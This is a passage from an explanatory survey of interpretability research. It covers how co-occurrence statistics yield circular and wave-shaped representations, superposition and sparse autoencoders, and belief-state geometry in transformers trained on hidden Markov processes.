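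a_n = √(2s / (1 + s²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

If s = 1, co-occurrence at a gap of half a year is about 37% of its value at zero gap, ignoring the contribution from going the other way round the calendar. The first amplitude is √(2/10.87), or about 0.43, and the second is √(2/40.48), or about 0.22. The exact formula for twelve months gives 0.43 and 0.23.

The slowest wave is the largest, so a plot of the two leading coordinates shows a circle. A third coordinate, 0.22 cos 2θ, bends the circle into a saddle. With January at 0°, it raises January and July by 0.22 and lowers April and October by 0.22. Researchers had already seen this saddle in language models.

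Karkada and colleagues estimated s from the text, so they did not have to fit the curve to the representations it was meant to predict. The predicted shape matched both Wikipedia word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute scale. Its simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

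### Years and maps

The sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so its table doesn't wrap round. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first coordinate climbs from the earliest year to the latest, and the second rises and falls once, which bends the line of years into an arc. Faster waves add ripples to the arc. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence with other years no longer depends only on the gap between dates.

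On a map, the leading patterns vary slowly from one side to the other. Karkada and colleagues used a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance, and found that its patterns were similar to those in Gemma's representations of the 48 contiguous US states. This test was looser because the states are irregularly spaced, so they had to compute the model's patterns numerically, and because they chose its two parameters by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mostly marked states whose names take two tokens.

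### Which results were new

Researchers found the circles first. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by similarity and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. They found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in circles in GPT-2, and the days and months in Mistral 7B. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles for modular addition, such as finding the month five months after November.

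Gurnee and Tegmark had already shown that linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from language models' activations. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described rippled curves in a model that has to decide when to break a line of text, which requires counting the characters so far. The co-occurrence derivation doesn't directly cover that case, because a running count of characters isn't a word and so has no row in the matrix.

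Karkada and colleagues cite all these findings as motivation, so explaining them counts as accommodation rather than prediction. But the derivation leaves little room for adjustment, because the waves follow by algebra once the counts depend only on the gap.

They also list two new predictions. If we plot any two coordinates of the years against each other, the points should trace a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two vibrations of different frequencies draw on an oscilloscope. The embeddings for historical years and for the 365 calendar dates both traced such curves.

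The second prediction is how the error falls as a probe reads position from more coordinates, starting with the strongest. These coordinates are waves, so the probe has to approximate a straight line by adding waves together. On a loop cut open at one point, the best single wave leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained, the best four leave 13%, and the best eight leave 7%. With r coordinates, the squared error should therefore fall roughly as 1/r along a line and as 1/√r on a map. In word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, the probe's error on its training examples fell at the predicted rate. On years held out of training, the error rose sharply when r reached the number of training examples, a familiar effect that a standard correction removes.

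These successes are weaker than they sound. The group published the predictions together with their tests, and both tests used embeddings computed from M itself. The tests could have failed if Wikipedia's counts had lacked the required symmetry, but the group had measured that symmetry directly. Gemma is the harder test because the proofs don't cover transformers, but there the group mainly checked shapes that others had already reported. The group suggests that large models inherit the geometry because they learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones.

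### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The months still form a circle in the right order after the counts of how often they co-occur with one another are deleted, so the circle does not depend on those counts. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but they actually edited the co-occurrence matrix. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and then computed embeddings of 1,000 numbers for 25,000 words. The products of the months' vectors came close to the deleted values. As elsewhere with word embeddings, they left May out when finding the circle, because "may" is usually a verb.

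They explain this through the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. December and January end up close together because they appear with similar words, even if they never appear with each other. In their model, each seasonal word is associated with a particular time of year, and the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. The edit changes only 144 entries, so its effect becomes negligible when there are many seasonal words.

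In the simple version of the theory, the circle depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words. Such embeddings keep only the strongest patterns, including the seasons. Embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros exactly and lose the circle.

Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The group chose the seasonal words by how well their embeddings lined up with those of the months, which made success more likely. Randomly chosen words also helped, but more slowly. The experiment supports the broader theory but shows that the derivation from the 12×12 table doesn't fully explain the circle.

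### Seven points or a ring

The derivation gives positions for words but doesn't show whether the space between them means anything. Engels and colleagues thought the space between the days of the week was meaningful, because mentioning an early hour moved a day's representation towards the previous day and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activations at an early layer around the ring in equal steps and measured how the output changed. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model were switching among seven states.

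They also combined 22 clock times with each day, which moved the representation by at most 6.3° around the ring, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activations along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but pushing them in a direction off the ring shifted it by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

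None of this refutes the theory, which correctly predicted that the seven words would lie in a circle. Researchers drew the continuous ring through those points themselves. The 365 calendar dates do fill in the loop of the year in word embeddings, but the text contains an expression for each date.

### How often a relation must appear

These derivations predict shapes, but not how much text a model needs before a regular code appears. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured this for factual relations such as country and capital. For each relation, they estimated a single linear map from the middle-layer activations for the subject ("France") to the final activations that produce the answer ("Paris"). They used the map to edit the subject's activations, for example to change the instrument the model names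 for Miles Davis from trumpet to guitar. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits worked.

Success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text, and less strongly with how often either appeared alone. Relations became reliably linear once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference.

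Some relations were linear below the threshold, and a model can also know facts without representing them linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

Someone with access to a model's training text could therefore count the pairs and predict which relations will be linear before examining the model's internals. But the prediction would rest on a correlation across three models, and Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with altered counts to test whether frequency is the cause. The co-occurrence theory doesn't explain the correlation either, because M compares each pair's count with the count expected by chance. A pair seen 20 times and one seen 20,000 times can therefore have the same entry, although the rarer pair's entry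 will be a noisier estimate.

Merullo and colleagues tested the relationship in reverse by training a statistical model on OLMo-7B to estimate how often a word had appeared in training from how linear its relations were. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual count for 65% of the objects, compared with 31% for guessing the average.

### What pairwise counts leave out

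A table of pairs doesn't distinguish "Alice gives Bob a book" from "Bob gives Alice a book". It also gives each word the same vector in every sentence. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the bare word "May", its representation was away from the circle of months at every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the representation moved to its place on the circle as it passed through the layers. The theory predicts where "May" should end up but doesn't explain how the model moves it there.

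Some representations depend entirely on the prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave language models short lists of invented facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and asked about one of them. Just before the answer, the activations represented the fact in question by its place in the list rather than by the person's name. Zhou took the average difference in activations between questions about the first fact and questions about the second, and added it to the activations for a new list with different names and foods. The model then tended to answer with the second fact of the new list. Across all moves between positions in four-fact lists, this worked 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random changes of the same size almost never did. Co-occurrence counts for "Petra" and "buckwheat"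 in the training text can't predict this representation, because adding the same difference works whatever names and foods are in the list.

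## The prediction that sparse features share neurons

If word vectors have 200 numbers each, 10,000 words can't all have perpendicular directions, so many of the directions have to overlap. Layers inside a language model have the same limit, because text has far more properties worth encoding than a layer has dimensions. In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when training should produce superposition and built small networks in which it does.

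Researchers had already seen that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and the idea began as an explanation for this. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons (superposition), some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, if a layer of two neurons encodes language along (1, 1) and formality along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the two directions are perpendicular and the layer has no more features than neurons.

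### Why overlap should pay

The argument starts from the observation that most features are sparse, meaning they are rarely present. Most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image don't contain a dog's head. If a layer used a separate dimension for each such feature, nearly all its dimensions would be inactive most of the time.

A network could instead store features along nearly perpendicular directions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 0 would mean perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one feature slightly changes the reading of every other, an effect called interference. When few features are present,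 interference is small, and a neuron with a negative constant and a ReLU can remove most of it. The network can then represent many more features with only occasional errors, so training should favor the overlapping code.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store five features in two numbers, and each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). It can space their directions 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. The cosine between two directions is then 0.31 if they are neighbours and −0.81 if they are not.

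If only feature 1 is present, measuring the activations along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU removes the negative numbers. To remove the 0.31s as well, the network can subtract a constant and lengthen its vectors to compensate:

reading of feature i = ReLU(1.447 × C_i − 0.447)

Here C_i is the sum of the cosines between feature i and every feature present. The readings depend heavily on how many features are present and which ones.

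| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reproduces a single feature perfectly, but when two neighbouring features are present, it reproduces both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are present, it recovers neither and outputs a weak feature 2 that isn't there.

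Whether this code is worth using depends on p, the probability that each feature is present. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and always guess the average, p, for the other three, which gives an expected squared error of 3p(1 − p). If p = 0.05, the alternative's error is 0.14 and the pentagon's is 0.03. If p = 0.5, two or more features are usually present at once and interfere with each other, so the pentagon's error is 1.5, twice the alternative's 0.75.

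*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a more general version of this comparison. When features are independent and rare, storing one more in a full layer produces a gain proportional to p and a loss from collisions proportional to p². For small enough p, the gain exceeds the loss, so a code without superposition is never the best.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such codes. Their toy network takes a list x of n features, squeezes it into d numbers, and tries to recover the list:

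h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

summed over features and examples, where I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions at any level of sparsity.

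The ReLU matters when two features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along a single axis, at +1 and −1. When only A is present, B reads as −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, zero. The code fails only when both features are present and partly cancel each other.

To study the transition, Elhage and colleagues trained networks that had one dimension for two features. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the chance of each feature being present from 100% down to 1%. They also calculated the loss for the three obvious codes: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, or storing both in opposite directions. The best code changes abruptly when its loss rises above that of another. The trained networks showed the same abrupt switch between ignoring a feature, storing it in the same dimension as the other, and giving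 it the whole dimension.

The polygons appeared in larger networks too. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly as sparsity rose, staying at one half over a wide range because the network kept using opposite pairs. Individual features clustered at other fractions, such as 2/3 for triangles (three features in two dimensions), 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. This resembles the physics problem of how electrons that repel one another spread over a sphere. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) later proved that if such a network uses all its capacity, its features must split into groups in separate subspaces, each spread evenly over its own.

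Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results, although the Redwood group found that the transition looked quite different with other activation functions. All of these results come from networks whose creators chose the features, made them sparse and trained the networks only to recover those features. Language models are trained to predict text, and nobody knows their features in advance, so superposition in them was still a prediction. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might be "too elegant to be true". They published these expectations before most of the tests but attached no probabilities to them.

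### Looking for the directions in language models

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover the set by searching for directions that rebuild every activation vector from only a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) derives the method from superposition in this way, though Yun and colleagues had already tried a similar search on a transformer in 2021. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a strength f_i for each of many candidate features and rebuilds the activations h from them:

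f_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = Σ f_i v_i + constant

If the directions v_i have length 1, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer and decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences and Arabic script, according to Anthropic's summary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million candidate features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, even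 though the SAE had been trained only on text. Other features responded to the same concept in several languages. Changing a feature's strength could change the model's behaviour accordingly.

Three claims can each be true without the others: that features overlap, that they are sparse, and that a fixed list of them explains the network. People often take these results as support for all three. A layer with a separate neuron for every rare feature has sparsity without overlap. Twelve features that rise and fall together around a yearly cycle can overlap in two dimensions even if all of them are always present. And a network with sparse, overlapping features could also use a code that no list of directions would capture, such as the onion representation, which stores symbols by size.

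The evidence for overlap is the best of the three. Residual streams typically have thousands of dimensions, so even if only a small fraction of the millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet are real and distinct, they can't all be perpendicular. An SAE can't show that features are sparse, because its training penalises answers that aren't. Its designer also chooses how many features it returns.

### Controls with random parts

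If SAEs discover what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the real models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described what each SAE feature responded to, and the researchers measured how well the description picked out the text that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only when a token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

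A random network still turns the same token into roughly similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that token, and a description like "responds to the word *bridge*" is easy to get right. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random ones stayed tied to one or a few, so the trained models did contain something more abstract that the usual score didn't capture. The result makes a feature's interpretability weaker evidence that the model learned it, and suggests that some of the sparsity comes from language itself, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

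Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite test, on artificial activations built to have superposition. They packed 3,200 known directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations about as well as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did and still miss most of the features, so poor results from an SAE are weak evidence against superposition.

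They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One version let each direction move up to 37° from its random starting point, so training still had a fair amount of influence. Even so, the standard scores barely depend on whether the SAE was free to find the right directions.

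### Whether there is a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features because it might let researchers show that a model lacks some harmful behaviour. Olah (2023) called the idea "vague" and "highly speculative" in *Interpretability Dreams*. So far, the length of the list has depended on the size of the SAE. Three SAEs of increasing size, trained on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million features that activated at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining 2%, 35% and 65% of their features never activated on that sample.

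Some of the additional features are new, and others are subdivisions of old ones, an effect called feature splitting. A single feature for French text might become separate features for French recipes and French news. The SAE's objective doesn't specify where the splitting should stop.

Absorption is a stranger failure, which the penalty on feature strengths helps to explain. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when the text mentions a dog. An SAE with those two features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It can instead learn one combined direction halfway between them, with strength √2, which rebuilds the activations equally well for a penalty of 1.41. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on dogs, although it still activates on animals that have no combined feature of their own. Anyone who used it to find every mention of an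 animal would miss the dogs, and the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs that started from different random values learned different features from the same data.

SAEs also fail to rebuild part of the activations. If this error consisted only of rare features, larger SAEs should eventually capture them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error in two by fitting the best linear map from a model's activations to the SAE's errors. The map predicted about half of the error. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredicted half stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. New SAEs trained on the unpredicted half did worse and found less interpretable features, yet that half still affected the model's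 predictions in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

If the trend continues, no SAE of this kind will account for everything, however many features it has. The remainder may be a code that isn't made of sparse directions, but some of it comes from the SAEs themselves. Engels and colleagues reduced the remainder slightly by choosing feature strengths more carefully, and more by using SAE outputs from earlier layers.

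A list of features can be useful without being complete. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests. They expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar attempts to trick the model than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of request. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

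An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have missed a harmful-intent feature, or that the model may have no such feature and the linear probe may combine many others. They doubted that a set of "true concepts" exists, and moved most of their effort away from SAE research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simpler methods could match SAEs at detecting misleading patterns in data, one of the uses that had looked promising. These results aren't evidence against overlap, since the successful probe also used a direction.

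### Features that occur together

Researchers have not found the polygons in language models. The calculations behind the polygons treat features as independent, but features such as "December" and "Christmas" are correlated. Elhage and colleagues had tried a few correlated features in their toy networks. Features that always occurred together received perpendicular directions if there was room, lay side by side if there was less, and merged into one if there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Olah reasoned that superposition would hide the relationships between features, because the best strategy was to overlap those that interfere least.

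Researchers instead found related features clustered together in language models, and the months arranged in a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain this by showing that interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". That would be an error if the words occurred independently, but in real text "Christmas" is often nearby, and the increase then makes the reading more accurate.

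They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on Wikipedia text. The features were 10,000 common words, each marked present or absent in a passage. The words' directions clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors a code that relies on the main patterns of co-occurrence, because the squared weights in such a code need to add up only to the number of dimensions, which is 200 in the smaller network. A code that keeps words apart and filters out the interference needs a vector of length about 1 for every word, so its squared weights add up to about 10,000.

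The months formed a circle in these networks, as they do in word embeddings, because the strongest patterns in a cyclic table of co-occurrences are slow waves. In a smaller experiment with 12 cyclic features, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Predicting the geometry therefore requires knowing how many dimensions the network has as well as how the features co-occur.

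Prieto and colleagues set out to explain clusters and circles that others had already reported, so their theory mostly accommodates known results. Their networks are also still far simpler than a language model. But correlations do make geometry more predictable in principle. When features are independent, a theorist can predict the polygon they form but not which feature will sit at which corner. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten training runs of small networks that had to represent 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The angles between particular classes correlated at only 0.17 from one run to another when the inputs were uncorrelated, and at 0.80 when correlations spanned all the classes.

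### How many features can fit

The toy model doesn't settle how much superposition a large layer can support. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two properties that Elhage and colleagues had treated together. Features are linearly represented if the activations are a sum of their directions, and linearly accessible if a linear probe can read each one back. Let n be the number of features and k the largest number present at once. If later layers can use any method to decode the activations, a classical theorem requires only about

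d ≈ k log(n/k)

dimensions, ignoring constant factors. If they must use linear probes, about k² log n dimensions are enough, and no arrangement can manage with fewer than about (k²/log k) log(n/k).

The required dimension d grows with the square of k because interference between features adds up. When k features are present, a reading stays within ε of the truth if each feature disturbs it by at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε², with the logarithm allowing for the worst pairs among many. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe does not lower this requirement much. The theorem still allows feature directions to cluster, because each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

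A layer can therefore hold exponentially many features, but only if few are present at once. Doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit, whereas doubling the number present at once requires about four times as many dimensions. If each feature instead has a fixed chance of being present, the number present at once grows with the total number of features. Elhage and colleagues note that the total can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although more features fit per dimension when each is rarer.

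The SAEs found roughly 300 features active on a typical token of Claude 3 Sonnet, so k is about 300 and k² is about 90,000. These numbers can't be converted into required widths because the constants in the bounds are unknown. The bounds also require accuracy on every possible combination of features, but a language model can make mistakes on combinations that almost never occur with little effect on its performance. It also may not need to read all 300 features at the same layer.

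## Predicting belief states from the theory of optimal prediction

The theory of superposition predicts how a network will fit its features into a layer, but not which features it will have. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed to study chaotic systems, goes further by specifying a set of points that should appear in a trained network's activations, up to a linear map such as a rotation or a stretch. This prediction requires a full description of the process that generates the training text.

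### Guessing a hidden state

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a machine with a set of internal states. At each step it emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the zero-one-random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random next".

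Each token has its own table T. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits that token and moves to state j. For the token 1, the rows are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (½, 0, 0), because "0 next" never emits a 1, "1 next" always does, and "random next" does half the time. For the token 0, the rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (½, 0, 0).

The observer's belief state η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After each token, Bayes's rule updates it to

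η′ = ηT / (ηT1)

where T is the table for the token just seen and 1 is a column of ones. The denominator adds up the entries of ηT, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

If the observer starts out considering the three states equally likely and sees a 1, then ηT = (1/6, 0, 1/3). Dividing by the sum of the entries, 1/2, gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, ηT = (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the third token is a 1, only "1 next" could have emitted it, so the machine must now be in "random next".

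| Tokens seen | "0 next" | "1 next" | "random next" | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After 1, 0 and after 1, 0, 1, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two beliefs give different predictions for the token after that. After 1, 0, 1, it is certain to be 0. After 1, 0, it depends on the next token. If the next token is 0, a 1 follows, and if it is 1, a random bit follows. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next token could not tell these two cases apart and would predict worse one step later.

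With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The zero-one-random process has only seven possible beliefs, but other processes have infinitely many.

### Why a network should hold these points

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on tokens from a hidden Markov model (HMM) would hold a linear image of the HMM's belief states. The reasoning is that a network can't reach the lowest possible error if it represents two pasts identically when they lead to different futures. That claim is a theorem for recurrent networks, which store all their information about the past in one vector.

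A transformer can attend to earlier tokens and recompute the belief whenever it needs to, which removes any inherent pressure to compress the past into a single summary, as *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer can predict every next token perfectly without having a belief state in the final vector from which it computes the prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore adds a second training objective, predicting the network's own next activations, to make transformers learn belief states.

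The theory also doesn't imply that the image will be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. For transformers, then, the theorem suggests the forecast but doesn't prove it. The update rule determines the shape itself, however, so there is nothing to adjust.

### The fractal

The main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version that Shai and colleagues chose, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then emits the resulting state's own token with 85% probability and each of the other tokens with 7.5% probability. An ideal observer who initially considers the three states equally likely would assign them probabilities of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after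 seeing an A, and about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) after then seeing a B.

Each token maps the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Three tokens produce three copies, each containing three smaller copies, and so on. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next token in sequences of ten tokens. They then ran every possible sequence through it and used linear regression to map its final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

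The shape emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

These controls don't rule out the simpler explanation that the network represents only next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probabilities of the three possible next tokens determine the belief exactly, through a linear map, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. Any network trained on this task has to compute them in some form.

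### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

A second process distinguishes between the two explanations. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No pair of tokens is correlated, so a theory based on pairwise co-occurrence would predict nothing here. The process has five hidden states. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next token.

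Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of these belief states with the distances between the true beliefs and with those between the next-token forecasts. R² was 0.95 for the beliefs and 0.31 for the next-token forecasts, where 1 is a perfect match. The network therefore represented differences between belief states that it didn't need for predicting the next token.

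The full geometry of the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. The theory permits this, because the final layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. But it would also have permitted a complete copy in the second layer, so it did not predict where the geometry would be. Combining layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier.

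Applying the theory also requires choosing a generator, because infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, each with its own belief states. Shai and colleagues assumed that networks would use the smallest generator. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested this assumption on processes that no finite HMM can generate. A model with a single quantum bit can generate one of these processes, and the beliefs about that bit lie in a disc. Networks trained on tokens from this process learned to represent the disc internally, although the networks themselves were classical.

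Across the three processes in the study, the angles between the networks' representations matched those of the smallest generator with an R² of at least 0.99. For the two processes without a finite HMM, an ordinary approximation matched with an R² between 0.36 and 0.56, but it used only the last three tokens, so it was a fairly weak baseline. Recurrent networks learned the same shapes as transformers, and the shapes were absent from untrained networks.

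### What attention does to the shape

The theory of optimal prediction leaves out how a transformer computes. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 and found the expected fractal only at the end of the layer. Halfway through, after attention, the activations formed a different fractal.

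They explained it by a limit of attention. The correct update depends on the whole sequence so far, but an attention head can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The best such sum starts from the belief before any tokens and adds one correction per token. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x, a correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so after four steps a correction has about 9% of its original weight. The trained networks' attention to earlier tokens faded at this rate.

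The equation explains the shape only after the fact, since the shape had been unexpected. But it also led to a prediction that could have failed. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the network should need two heads that push in opposite directions. Networks with two heads did find the predicted solution, while those with one head performed worse and formed an incomplete version of the geometry.

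The match after attention was close when each state emitted its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, and weaker outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive how the rest of the layer turns the shape after attention into the final one.

### One joint belief or several small ones

Most interesting data come from many processes running at once, which makes the full belief very large. Suppose two independent switches are on with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. A joint belief covers the four combinations, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, and takes three numbers to specify because the four sum to 1. A factored belief stores only 0.8 and 0.6, and the joint probabilities can be recovered by multiplication. The saving grows exponentially with the number of parts.

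Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used this to test two predictions against each other. They ran five hidden processes side by side, three of them Mess3 and two of the quantum kind, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The tokens gave no indication that they were combinations of separate outputs. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs vary in two dimensions each, for a total of 10.

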